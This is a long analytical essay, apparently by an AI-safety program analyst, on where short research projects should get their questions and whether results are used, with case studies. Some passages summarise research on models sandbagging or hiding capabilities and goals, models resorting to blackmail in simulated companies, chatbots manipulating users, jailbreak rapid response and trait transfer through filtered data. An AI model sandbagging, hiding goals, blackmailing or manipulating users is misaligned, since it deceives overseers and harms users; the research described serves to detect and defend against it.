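A gain of 0.40 would move a deck from the middle of the baseline group to about its 65th percentile. Choosing the idea had the largest effects on novelty, raising it from 3.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and on the pretend investment, raising it from about $14,000 to $31,000. The gain in feasibility was smaller and could be due to chance. Choosing teammates helped about half as much overall, and that result is only marginally significant in the more cautious of the two analyses.

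If the two benefits had added together, teams that chose both would have gained about 0.60, but they gained 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The adjusted scores account for differences between semesters, mentors and evaluators, and for the order in which evaluators read the decks. Adjusting for mentors matters because they weren't evenly spread across the four groups. It also changes the results a lot, since the simple averages show much less benefit from choosing an idea and almost none from choosing teammates. Teams that chose only their idea score highest either way, so that finding is more secure than the exact figure of 0.40.

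### Why choosing helped, and why it stopped helping

One explanation is that teams chose ideas that suited them. In a survey at the end of the course, teams that had chosen only their idea rated its fit with their interests and abilities about a point higher than the baseline teams. Boss and colleagues estimate that better fit accounts for about 13% of the gain from choosing ideas, or roughly 0.05 of the 0.40. They attribute part of the rest to motivation, but they couldn't verify what students told them about it. Dahlander and Ihl (2016) had registered changes in motivation as a main outcome in *Choosing Team Members versus Ideas* before the results came in, so the experiment was meant to reveal more about motivation than it did.

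The chosen ideas don't seem to have been better than the assigned ones. The researchers had 15 of them written up in the same style as the 15 assigned ones, and 20 online raters found no significant difference in novelty, market potential or likely success. The check was small and the raters weren't investors. But if the raters were right, the students who chose did better because of how they developed their ideas over the following weeks. That supports the argument that people work harder or better on a topic of their own, but not the argument that they find better questions.

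Boss and colleagues suspect that overconfidence hurt the teams that chose both their teammates and their idea. These teams rated their chance of success nearly 14 points higher than the baseline teams did, but evaluators saw hardly any difference. Teams that chose only their idea had much more reason to be confident, yet were no more confident than the baseline teams. The researchers suggest that working with friends on one's own idea feels like success too early, so the team stops experimenting and listening to criticism. However, they asked students about their project's chances only at the end of the course, and attendance, their one rough measure of effort, didn't differ between the groups. The teams that chose both also reported the best fit, so a lack of interest in the idea can't be the problem.

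This result should worry hackathon organisers in particular, because their participants often choose both topics and teammates. Organisers could let people choose topics and then assign them to teams, perhaps grouping strangers with similar interests. Whether this would help depends on how well people know each other beforehand. The Hamburg students could team up with friends from their degree, but many hackathon participants have never met, so their choice of teammates may already be close to random. Most GovAI fellows and BlueDot participants pursue projects of their own, so for them the relevant comparison is between choosing an idea and receiving one.

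### From pitch decks to research

Investors' opinions of a pitch deck are a reasonable measure of a start-up's early success, since founders have to persuade people like these to get funding, but they are a poor measure of whether research will be used. Nobody in the experiment had to find out whether an answer was true or get it to someone before a deadline. The evaluators had also agreed to read every deck, whereas a lab's safeguards team has not agreed to read every hackathon project.

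The students also had to take the course, and some presumably had little interest in entrepreneurship. For them, choosing an idea may have been what made the work bearable. People who apply for a safety fellowship have already chosen the field, so they may gain less from also choosing the topic.

Free choice might have looked less effective if the experiment had compared it with assignment by a good mentor. Boss and colleagues gave the comparison group ideas at random, without considering who would be good at what, and they acknowledge that real organisations try to do better. A mentor who interviews a fellow and then picks a suitable project would provide some of the same fit as free choice. The experiment's random assignment is closer to giving a team a random entry from a list of open problems, which few programs would defend.

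### What newcomers don't know

The main objection to free choice is that newcomers don't know what decision-makers need or what other people have already tried. The students in Hamburg had some idea of what a customer wants, since almost anyone can think of a product they would buy, but hardly any newcomer has seen a lab decide whether to release a model. BlueDot acknowledges this problem when it steers beginners away from AI strategy because they have limited context about the field.

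Greater effort can make up for only part of this. In the safeguard example, a careful study was worth 17 units to a lab that read it in time. Suppose that people who choose their own topic do distinctly better work, so that they detect a better safeguard 90% of the time instead of 80% and raise a false alarm 5% of the time instead of 10%. Their study is worth

0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 27 − 3.5 = 23.5

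That is a gain of more than a third. But suppose an assigned question has a 50% chance of reaching the lab in time, because somebody there wanted the answer, and a chosen question has a 25% chance. The assigned study is then worth 8.5 and the chosen one about 5.9. The chosen study is worth more only if its chance of reaching the lab is above 36%. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured how much choosing a topic improves the accuracy of research, and they are generous about the effect of motivation.

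The objection is weaker when the research is meant for people in a field or country the participant already knows. Somebody who has worked in a bank's compliance department knows what its staff worry about and whom to send the report to. A Colombian researcher may be more likely than anyone at an AI lab to know which ministry keeps records of drone attacks. Such people don't know what AI researchers have already done, but a supervisor can often tell them in one meeting. Teaching the supervisor about banking would take much longer. Free choice makes the most sense for people like these, and the least for a recent graduate who learned about AI safety from the same course as everyone else.

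### Choosing from a menu

One compromise is to let participants choose from a list of vetted questions. The people who write the list can check that each question is still unanswered and that someone would use the answer. Participants, who know their own interests and abilities better than the organisers do, can then pick the question that suits them.

Participants should be able to find a question that suits them well even on a short list. If fit is a matter of luck, the best of *n* questions will on average suit a person better than *n*/(*n* + 1) of all possible questions. That puts a single assigned question at the 50th percentile, the best of five at the 83rd and the best of 15 at the 94th, so the 15 ideas in Hamburg would have been plenty. The formula assumes that the questions differ in ways people care about, which 15 variations on one mentor's agenda would not, and that people can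 tell from a short description what will suit them.

The experiment doesn't show whether a menu works, because no team was allowed to choose among the 15 ideas. Fit explained only about an eighth of the benefit of choosing. If most of the rest came from having some say, a menu would do nearly as well as free choice. If it came from pride in having thought of the idea, a menu would do much worse, because people would treat a question from it much like an assigned one.

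The organisers of a large hackathon could test whether it matters who chooses the question. They would collect questions from a lab or a regulator and randomly divide the teams into three groups. Teams in the first group would each be given one of these questions, teams in the second would choose one, and teams in the third would devise their own within the same theme. The lab or regulator would then read the reports without knowing which group each came from, and say which ones it would act on. With 216 submissions, each group would have 72, which is enough for a fair chance of detecting a difference in quality of 0.40, but probably not one of 0.20.

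## Whether a short project is for training researchers or answering questions

An experiment like that would show which teams write reports that a lab would act on. Some organisers would find the result interesting but not relevant to their programs, which they run mainly to produce researchers. Much of the dispute over where questions should come from reflects disagreement about what a short project is for.

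### Three views of the purpose

On the *training view*, a short project is mainly for training the researcher. A paper from a ten-week fellowship may be out of date in two years, but whoever wrote it can go on doing better work for much longer. The topic should therefore teach the researcher something, and whether anyone needs the result matters less. An already answered question can even work well, since the mentor can check the newcomer's work against the known answer. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) looks back on two years as a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy and names the high return on such programs as a particular surprise. Apart's stated purpose is similar. JaimeRV describes it as turning technical talent into published AI safety researchers, through a funnel that admits almost anyone and deliberately drops most of them along the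 way.

On the *answers view*, a short project should produce a result that somebody needs soon. A company that will release a model in March can't wait for a newcomer to become a good researcher. This view is stronger if powerful AI is near, because a trained researcher then has fewer years to use the training. Anthropic's interpretability team reasoned similarly when it moved towards work that could help within 18 months.

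Short timelines weaken the case for recruiting outsiders much more than the case for speeding up people who would have joined the field anyway. Luke Marks, a former Apart fellow, estimates that the fellowship brought 1.5 to 2 years of career progress that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a program lets someone start useful work after one year instead of two and a half. The field gains a year and a half of that person's work whether the important decisions are ten years away or three, and the gain shrinks only if they are less than two and a half years away. If the person would never have joined otherwise, the field gains nine years of work when the decisions are ten years away, but only two when they are three years away.

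On the *discovery view*, the best results are ones whose use nobody could have foreseen, so requiring projects to name a user in advance would screen them out. *Why I funded PIBBSS* makes a similar case for a program that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. It argues that labs and MATS already support a good deal of research, so it makes sense for somebody to back a wide range of neglected, speculative projects that might matter a great deal if AI development goes badly. The same post describes "connectors", who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors can take years to develop and few employers are looking for them, so a program that produced several would look poor if judged by job placements.

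### What the programs count

The figures that the programs publish best fit the view that short projects are for training researchers. JaimeRV gives figures for Apart, Anthropic reports on its own fellows, and MATS (2026) includes its figures in a call for applicants.

| Program | People | Research | Careers | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart, to November 2025 | 5,000+ participants in 45 hackathons; 105 fellows | 485 hackathon reports; 22 peer-reviewed papers | 30 placements at more than 20 organisations | No count |
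| Anthropic, 2026 | 200+ fellows | Over 65% have published work from the fellowship | Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time | No count |
| MATS, June 2026 | 500+ researchers | 200+ papers with over 12,300 citations | Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded startups in the field | No count |

The rows are hard to compare because Anthropic counts fellows who have published, while Apart counts papers. If two fellows write a paper together, both raise Anthropic's percentage, but the same paper would add only one to Apart's 22. Citations are even harder to interpret because old papers keep collecting them regardless of what current fellows do. In a call that closed in January 2026, MATS reported more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. By June, the number of papers had grown by about a third and the number of citations by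 two-thirds.

The career figures also reflect both whom a program selects and what it does for them. A program that chose the strongest applicants and taught them nothing would still have successful alumni. MATS has tried to separate the two effects by asking alumni what difference it made. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 16 respondents, a fifth of the total, reported an extra outcome such as founding an organisation. One said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another thought that a research agenda like that of Timaeus, a second new organisation, would probably have appeared anyway, but later. These are informed guesses, because people can't observe the career they would otherwise have had. If the guess about Apollo is right, MATS may have influenced more decisions through one alumnus's organisation than through a whole cohort's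 papers, and a count of decisions changed by fellows' projects would miss that organisation's influence.

None of these figures measures how many decisions the projects changed. Apart and Anthropic give examples of results that people used, but a few examples can't establish a rate. So the figures can't show which source of questions leads to more use, and comparing sources by them will probably give a biased answer. Suppose two programs run ten projects each. The first gets its questions from a lab. Three of its results change what the lab does, but the lab keeps most of the work private, so only two papers appear. The second lets participants choose their own questions and publishes eight papers, none of which affects a decision. Judged by published papers, the second program looks four times as productive.

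The bias tends to favor mentor-set agendas at well-known labs, because their fellows publish and the labs hire some of them. It tends to undervalue questions from users, because the answers are often confidential or take the form of code. METR, for example, kept its bounty tasks off the public web. A program with excellent careers and citations may also have changed many decisions, but the figures are not evidence either way because they don't count decisions.

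Targets can also influence the choice of question. Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. A fellow who spent the whole program helping a safeguards team with a private test would have missed that target, however much the team needed the help. A mentor who knows about the target will therefore propose a project that can be published.

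### A discovery nobody had asked for

Subliminal learning, in which one model passed a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers, is a good test of the discovery view. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. AI developers commonly filter those outputs, hoping that the model being trained will learn only from the good ones.

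There seems to be no published account of how the question first arose. Alex Cloud and Minh Le were Anthropic fellows, but their six co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and at the nonprofit Truthful AI, so the idea could have come from a mentor's pitch, a fellow or a collaborator. One possible precursor is *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, another project Cloud worked on, which studied how to remove dangerous knowledge from models. In a preliminary test, that team filtered the forbidden material out of a student model's training data, but the student still did well on that material. Filtering worked in a second setting.

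A member of the team gave an example of how the material could leak. Suppose the teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two places, and someone deletes every sentence about the first. When the teacher completes a harmless sentence about the second, it still gives the first place a high probability, and the student learns from those probabilities. A researcher who had seen this might well wonder how little the data could contain and still pass something on, but that connection is a guess. Unlike subliminal learning, the leak in this example depends on what the sentence is about.

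The work fitted within a short project. Anthropic had planned to match its first fellows with projects in March 2025, and the results came out on 22 July. According to the podcast episode *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*, the team first meant to use a love of eagles but switched to owls because they had fewer associations that could confuse the results. The researchers searched the filtered data for traces of the traits, by eye and with AI classifiers, and found nothing reliable. They also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will move the student towards the teacher.

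A co-author wrote in the discussion under the forum version of Cloud and colleagues' paper that the theorem alone would not have led them to expect the result. The co-author had put a simplified version of the problem to two leading AI models of the time, and both gave the answer that the theorem rules out. The effect also had limits that the team could not fully explain. For instance, an attempt to pass on wealth-seeking behaviour failed.

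Other researchers soon built on the finding. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that a model's internal representations tie certain numbers to certain words, so making "owl" more likely also makes some numbers more likely. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* suggests a benefit of the effect needing a shared starting point. If a model behaves well but has hidden bad tendencies, distilling it into a freshly initialised student might pass on the behaviour without the tendencies. In the original paper, published in Nature in 2026, the team acknowledged that traits like a favourite animal are simple and that more complex ones need further study, according to Nature Asia.

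*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes that the effect is general. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap way of retraining a model that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer that retrains all of a model's weights has less reason to worry about the effect. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works, but some of the clearest results came from OpenAI's models.

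The closest thing to a practical consequence is a warning from Owain Evans, one of the co-authors. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans advises developers to be very careful about distilling from a model that might be misaligned, even if they filter its outputs. Evans also describes a case at Google DeepMind in which some Gemini models tended to insist that it couldn't really be 2026, and another Gemini model picked up the habit even though researchers had filtered out examples of it. The models had been trained separately, so Evans thinks the filters probably missed some subtle meaning in the data, which would make this related to the effect in the original paper but not the same. None of these accounts identifies a developer that changed how it trains models because of that paper.

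So the finding supports the discovery view with one qualification, which is that although nobody foresaw the answer, its use was fairly easy to foresee. Any company that distils models and filters the training data has a reason to ask whether filtering removes a teacher's bad traits, but its staff would probably not have checked, because the answer seemed obvious. In the safeguard example, a weak study had no value to a team that was already nearly sure. But a cheap, repeatable experiment with a striking result can change the mind of even someone who was nearly sure. The discovery view is strongest for beliefs that everyone in a field holds and nobody has tested.

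Hindsight flatters the view as well. People discuss subliminal learning because it worked, and they don't discuss the exploratory projects that found nothing.

### What each view implies for the choice of source

If a short project is meant to train researchers, how the question is chosen matters more than who wants the answer. Participants learn to choose questions through practice, and they learn judgement from a mentor who explains why most of their ideas won't work. Published lists of problems are useful even when they are out of date, because an old problem can still teach the methods. Questions from users are riskier, because a lab that needs a result by a certain date has little patience with a beginner's mistakes.

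If the purpose of a short project is to answer questions, it is better to take those questions from people who will use the results, or from mentors whose own teams will act on them. A question from a list or a participant's own idea qualifies only after somebody has found a reader for the result.

Users are a poor source of questions for projects aimed at discovery, because they mostly ask about problems they already have. Mentors with a record of surprising results and participants from unusual backgrounds are better sources. It also helps if people are free to change the question halfway through. 80,000 Hours describes a finding that no user would have commissioned. Evans's team was trying to make sense of some odd results when it found by accident that a model trained on outdated bird names began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked for a recent invention, it might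 name the electric telegraph.

But a program needs to be large to rely on discoveries. Suppose one exploratory project in 50 produces something worth 1,000 units and the rest produce nothing. The average is 20 units per project, slightly more than the 17 for the careful safeguard study. But a program with ten such projects has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finding nothing, while one with 200 has about a 2% chance. Anthropic or a big funder can accept the larger program's odds. A local group with ten places and its funders would both have to accept that the group is a small part of a larger portfolio.

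### When one project has two aims

A single project can serve more than one purpose. Le went from independent researcher to Anthropic fellow to full-time employee there, so the project that discovered subliminal learning also launched a career. METR got both test tasks and a new employee from its hackathon. Apart relies on this overlap, because it chooses whom to support by the quality of their work.

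The aims conflict when something goes wrong. Suppose a fellow's main experiment fails in week six of ten, and the failure looks strange. If the aim is to train the fellow, the mentor should ask questions and let the fellow work out what happened, even if that takes two weeks. If a lab is waiting for the answer, the mentor should fix the experiment or narrow the question to fit the remaining four weeks. If the program is looking for discoveries, the fellow should perhaps drop the original question and investigate the strange result. They can't do all three in four weeks, so they should agree before the project starts which aim comes first, and tell any lab that is counting on the answer.

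## Whether results are used more when someone asked for them

A lab that is counting on an answer is presumably more likely to use it than a lab that gets the same answer without asking. The case for taking questions from users depends heavily on this assumption, but nobody seems to have tested it on short AI safety projects. The best experiment on a similar question took place in the US Congress.

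### A trial with 96 congressional offices

Crowley and colleagues studied a program that finds out what lawmakers need to know about child and family policy, then introduces them to researchers who can help. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the program or to a comparison group that received little more than publicly available research material. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers either to join the program or to receive standard training materials.

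An office in the program went through these steps:

1. A trained policy associate met the office's staff, often in person, and asked about their goals and the evidence they lacked.
2. The organisers gathered researchers who knew those subjects and taught them how Congress works, including the rules on lobbying.
3. They matched a team of these researchers with the office and arranged meetings, aiming to respond quickly because political priorities can change within days.
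4. The office could then ask for more, such as a short brief, a witness for a hearing or comments on the wording of a bill.

About six months later, staff in these offices valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues than staff in the comparison offices did. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how much they valued research for making decisions directly, or for defending and attacking existing proposals.

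Crowley and colleagues also examined the 2,029 pieces of legislation that the 96 offices introduced in the six months from April 2019. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained language about research. Offices in the program were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, but 23% more of them introduced one with research language. It isn't clear whether this means 23 percentage points or a share that was 23% larger. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill, so if the groups were equal in size, the figures would be roughly 77% against 54% on the first reading and 72% against 58% on the second. Either would be a substantial effect. The groups hadn't differed in the six months before the trial. Because bills are public, the result also doesn't depend on what staff chose to report in a survey.

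### What the trial leaves open

The results only partly support the case for user-supplied questions, because the program combined asking offices what they needed with personal contact, and the comparison offices got neither. Those offices may have used less research because nobody had asked them, or because they didn't know a researcher they could phone. Someone who brought them a relevant paper they hadn't requested, and then stayed in touch, might have had much the same effect as the program.

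Two of the researchers, Crowley and Scott, explained the reasons for the combination in Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023). They argued that expecting policymakers to look for research themselves doesn't work well, nor does pushing research at them, and that success depends on trust between the two sides. They had reached a similar view in an earlier experiment with more than 400 community leaders from schools, police forces and parents' groups, who worked together on preventing drug use among young people. Leaders in the program were twice as likely as those in the control group to be able to identify an intervention backed by good evidence. That program relied on structured, long-term contact, which suggests that contact may account for a good part of the effect in Congress too.

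A bill with research language in it also isn't necessarily a better decision. A bill could count if it cited published findings or if it called for a new study, which a sponsor can do without having read any research. A sponsor can also add a reference to evidence after settling everything else in the bill. Crowley and Scott point out that, over about 30 years, federal bills on behavioral health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. Among juvenile justice bills, those that named a type of study, such as a randomised trial, were 65% more likely to get out of committee. But sponsors may take more trouble over bills they already expect to pass, so the citations may not be what made those bills more likely to succeed. Passing also doesn't show that a bill is good.

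The finding on direct decisions is the most awkward one for anyone who wants to take questions from users, because those questions are meant to settle decisions. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the program focused less on answering specific policy questions because it built relationships and encouraged open-ended discussion. If so, the requests in the trial were much less specific than a lab's question about which of two filters to install by March. The survey also measured how useful staff thought research was for decisions, which may differ from how often they used it. The lack of change in that measure is therefore weak evidence that specific requests don't work.

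One result from a pilot before the trial carries over to AI safety more easily. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the organisers matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which produced 79 separate requests for evidence, or about eight per office. The requests included briefs, speakers and policy analysis, so many would be far too small or too vague for a ten-week project. But an organiser who believes that officials or labs have no questions to offer may not have met with them and asked.

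### A weekend idea that a government tested

AI safety has had no trial of its own on this question, so people in the field mostly point to individual projects whose results somebody used. The best documented of these projects is about how to catch a model sandbagging.

In June 2024, Apart Research and Apollo Research held a hackathon on detecting deception in AI models, with 189 participants and 21 final entries. *An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation*, a post about the event, describes the entry by a team of five that included Cameron Tice, a recent biology graduate. The team added random noise to a model's parameters in small steps and tested the model after each one. Noise normally makes a model worse, but the team reasoned that underperforming on purpose is more complicated than just answering, so a little noise might disrupt the underperformance first and briefly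 raise the model's scores. They saw this pattern in two small open models. The method couldn't recover a model's full ability, so the team came to see it as a warning sign that would prompt a closer look.

The project continued after the weekend, and by the end of the year it had eight authors and a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues) presented the method as a way to find sandbagging without knowing in advance what it looks like inside the model. A year later the project became a paper in the main conference, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025). Its ten authors included all five members of the original team. The weekend produced the idea and the first evidence, and the conference paper followed about 18 months later.

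In November 2025, JaimeRV told potential donors that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used the work. Both organisations have published material that helps check this claim.

The institute's own account, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following month. It describes an exercise in which one team prepared a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The researchers examined ten detection methods. They tried an adapted version of the noise method after the main exercise, when they already knew which models were hiding their abilities. It improved scores inconsistently and couldn't distinguish models that were holding back from models that merely had room to improve. The other methods had mixed success. The summary in the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging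 detection* concludes that the exercise found no single solution and that current methods may not be good enough to detect sandbagging reliably.

The institute therefore confirms that it used the method, meaning that it tried the method and found it unreliable. A donor who read in November that the institute "used" it would probably have imagined something better. This is still a real use, because an institute that tests models for governments has to choose which checks to trust, and a disappointing result helps with that choice as much as a good one. The result is not conclusive, since Taylor and colleagues worked with only a handful of models that they had trained to hold back, and a model that decided by itself to hold back might respond differently to noise.

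Several people at Anthropic have worked with the idea. Fabien Roger co-wrote the NeurIPS paper with nine others and also wrote *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, which builds on the team's earlier results. Roger called the results up to that point "lukewarm" but thought the approach deserved more research, partly because people had tried so few ways of adding noise. An Anthropic team that studies model auditing tried a related technique, adding noise to the internal activity of a model trained to hide a goal. The model revealed the goal slightly more often than before, but still in under 1% of its answers, and the team reported this as a negative result. Samuel Marks, a member of that team, also co-wrote the institute's paper. All of this is research, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly that it relied on the method in a decision about a model.

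The organisers chose the theme, and the team came up with the idea. One of the organisers, Apollo, tests models for deceptive behaviour and so had an interest in the answer. There is no sign that anyone at the institute requested the work, but one of its teams had made sandbagging detection a main focus. The participants had correctly guessed what a user was worried about, and that was enough for the institute to spend time on their method.

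### A safeguard inside Anthropic

The strongest claim that a result was used is for the Anthropic fellow's method of responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which became part of the company's ASL-3 safeguards. These safeguards include measures to stop models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When somebody finds a way around these measures, the method gives the company an alternative to leaving the gap open or taking the model offline.

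This is the only one of the four cases in which a result became part of a system that protects real models. Anthropic is the only source for this claim, though, and an outsider can't tell how much of the fellow's method is in the deployed version.

It is also unclear whether the safeguards team asked for the method. Anthropic doesn't say how long the project took either, though its fellowships now last four months. Whoever had the idea, the fellow worked with people who could take it to the safeguards team in person. A student who invented the same method at a weekend event might never have found out whom to send it to.

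Anthropic describes four other projects on the same page. In one, fellows built AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts. In another, they tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail. In a third, they released a tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an output, which other researchers have since been able to use. In the fourth, they discovered subliminal learning. All four projects may have influenced what people did, but the rapid-response work is the only work that Anthropic says became part of its safeguards.

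### A benchmark and an invitation

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench* to test whether chatbots manipulate their users. They wrote prompts designed to elicit one of six kinds of bad behaviour, such as favouring the developer's products or quietly changing the meaning of a text the model is supposed to summarise. They then used AI models to generate more prompts like these, for a total of 660. They ran the prompts on 14 models and had three AI models judge each of the 9,240 resulting conversations. On average, 48% of the conversations contained the behaviour the prompt targeted, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

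Esben Kran and colleagues acknowledge that the work grew out of Apart's sprints, but they don't say which sprint or whose idea it was. Kran, the lead author, was Apart's chief executive, so this was not a typical team of newcomers. The paper was given a talk at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, which few papers receive.

A regulator could plausibly want such a test, because the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and someone has to determine whether a given model uses them. According to JaimeRV, the paper led the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the Act, to invite Kran to give technical help with tests for manipulation. The post's opening summary goes further and lists the AI Office among the bodies that have used Apart's work. Such an invitation is useful and may do more good than a citation would, but the office could well have wanted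 Kran's general knowledge of the subject and never run the benchmark.

The AI Office doesn't seem to have published anything that would settle this. The closest evidence is a study that an outside expert, Vanschoren (2025), wrote for the European Commission's research centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. The research centre ran the expert group behind the study in close collaboration with the AI Office. Vanschoren describes testing for harmful manipulation as being at an early stage and gives six benchmarks as examples, but DarkBench isn't among them. Its absence is only weak evidence against the claim, because the list isn't meant to be complete, the study doesn't represent the Commission's views, and officials may use tests that they don't write about.

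Apart makes a similar claim for its critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta ran on its Llama models. The team gave the critique to Meta staff at a conference, and the AI Office later invited people from Apart to join a panel at a workshop on evaluations. This is again evidence that the right people received the work and thought well of the team. JaimeRV doesn't say whether Meta changed its tests, which is the more important question.

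### A report that needed examples

In 2023 Apart and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a hackathon on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The foundation was preparing a report on the subject, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues published in February 2025 as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The 44-author report sorts the risks into three kinds of failure: systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that should compete may collude. Its case studies include some new experiments, for example on AI systems that fail to coordinate while driving and on networks of AI systems that spread false claims.

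An appendix to the report confirms that the case studies came partly from the hackathon. The foundation had a use for the results before the weekend began, and it used them. This is the clearest example among the four of a result that somebody had asked for, much as METR had asked for its tasks. The foundation published the confirmation itself, although two people from Apart, Kran and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, co-wrote the report.

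The use was modest. Hammond and colleagues needed illustrations for an argument, and any of several experiments could have served. No decision depended on the result of any one experiment. The report as a whole may change how labs and governments think about testing AI systems in groups, since it recommends that they stop testing each system only in isolation. If anyone acts on that advice, the hackathon will have contributed a little.

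### The four cases together

| Project | Who posed the question | Time | Who used the result, and for what | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise method for sandbagging | Apart and Apollo set the theme, and the team had the idea | A weekend, then about 18 months to the main paper | The AI Security Institute tested it as a detection method; Anthropic researchers built on it and tried a related technique | The institute, Anthropic researchers and Apart |
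| Rapid response to jailbreaks | Not public; Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas | Not stated; fellowships now last four months | Anthropic, as part of its ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic, which also runs the program |
| DarkBench | Not public; it began at an Apart sprint | Not stated | The EU AI Office reportedly invited the lead author to advise on manipulation tests | Apart only |
| Multi-agent case studies | Apart and the Cooperative AI Foundation | A hackathon in 2023, with the report in February 2025 | The foundation, as examples in its report | The report, which Apart staff co-wrote |

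"Used" here can mean that a company built a method into its defences, that a government institute tried a method and found it inadequate, that an author needed an example, or that an official wanted to talk to somebody. Only the jailbreak case clearly fits the usual meaning of the word. Confirmation from users makes the claims more precise but makes most of them sound less impressive.

These cases show no clear link between requests and use. The Cooperative AI Foundation clearly asked for the work it used. Anthropic may or may not have asked for the rapid-response method, and nobody appears to have asked for the other two. Among the successful projects, having someone close to the user was more common than having a request. Anthropic's fellow had a mentor at the company, the foundation helped run its own hackathon, and an Anthropic researcher became a co-author of the noise paper. Like the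 congressional trial, these cases can't separate the effect of a request from the effect of contact.

The institute's test of the noise method is the best evidence against the idea that results need a request or a personal connection to be used, though both papers had a co-author from Anthropic and the teams may have had unreported contact. It helped that the method was simple to describe and easy to try. Strangers are much more likely to use a result they can check in an afternoon than one that takes a month.

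### Why success stories can't settle it

The programs picked all four of these cases as examples of their best work, and Apart had 485 hackathon reports to choose from. JaimeRV highlights three pieces of research, each of which arguably had a user, and mentions the multi-agent report and METR's tasks elsewhere in the same post. Dividing three by 485 would not give a valid success rate. The true number of reports used could be higher, because Apart won't have heard about every use, or lower, if a stricter observer didn't count an invitation as use.

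This problem affects the comparison between sources of questions even more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three of the 485 reports led to real use, two on topics that participants chose and one on a user's question. Which source did better depends on how many reports came from each. If 450 were on chosen topics and 35 on users' questions, the rates would be 0.4% and 2.9%, and users' questions would have done more than six times as well. If 100 were on chosen topics and 385 on users' questions, chosen topics would have done nearly eight times as well. Nobody has published how many reports belong in each group, so counting the successes from each source would not show which did better.

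Programs also put more effort into projects that look promising. After the hackathon, the noise project got 18 more months, new co-authors and help from Apart, while most of the other 20 entries presumably got much less. If the institute had paid attention only to this entry, the reason might have been the question, the team or the extra work. Apart's selection is deliberate and probably sensible, but it means a project's later success can't show that its original question was good.

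Once a lab has adopted a method, the people involved naturally tend to remember that the lab needed it all along. Projects that a lab requested and then ignored are also much less likely to appear on anyone's website, and without knowing how many there are, we can't tell how often requests lead to use. Neither the British policy fellowship nor the mathematicians' study groups publish a list of requests that came to nothing, so the same information is missing for them.

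A first improvement would be to follow every project from a few events, including the failures. The 2024 deception hackathon would suit this well because it had just 21 final entries. Someone could record where each question came from, using only the entry and the event's own pages, and then ask the teams and the likely users what happened afterwards. This would take a few days of emails and give the first real rates of use. It wouldn't show that requests cause use, because stronger teams might prefer or avoid questions from well-known labs. Showing that would require assigning questions to teams at random.

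### A comparison that could

The experiment would have to vary the request and the contact separately, which the congressional trial did not do. For example, ten organisations, including labs, evaluators and government bodies, could take part in a hackathon with 80 teams. Each organisation would write four questions it wants answered. Outside experts would write four more that they think the organisation should want answered, on similar subjects and of similar difficulty. The organisers would randomly assign each team one of the 80 questions. Within each kind of question, they would then randomly choose which teams get two half-hour calls with someone at the organisation. The other teams would only send in their reports.

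| | Two calls with the organisation | No calls |
|---|---|---|
| Question from the organisation | 20 teams | 20 teams |
| Question from outside experts | 20 teams | 20 teams |

Comparing the 40 teams in the top row with the 40 in the bottom row would show what a request adds, and comparing the columns would show what contact adds. If contact helped only with requested questions, the results might suggest this, but 20 teams in each of the four groups would be too few to be sure. Every organisation would receive eight reports, which would take about four hours to read at half an hour each.

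The number of projects the experiment needs depends on what counts as use. Suppose that organisations try out the results of 20% of the unrequested projects and 50% of the requested ones, for instance by running the code. An experiment with 80 projects would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Changed decisions are much rarer. If 2% of unrequested projects and 6% of requested ones changed a decision, the experiment would need about 750 projects for the same chance of detecting the difference, which is more than the 485 reports from Apart's first 45 hackathons. So a single event should record earlier steps, such as whether anyone read the report, replied to it or ran the code, and several events could pool their data on decisions.

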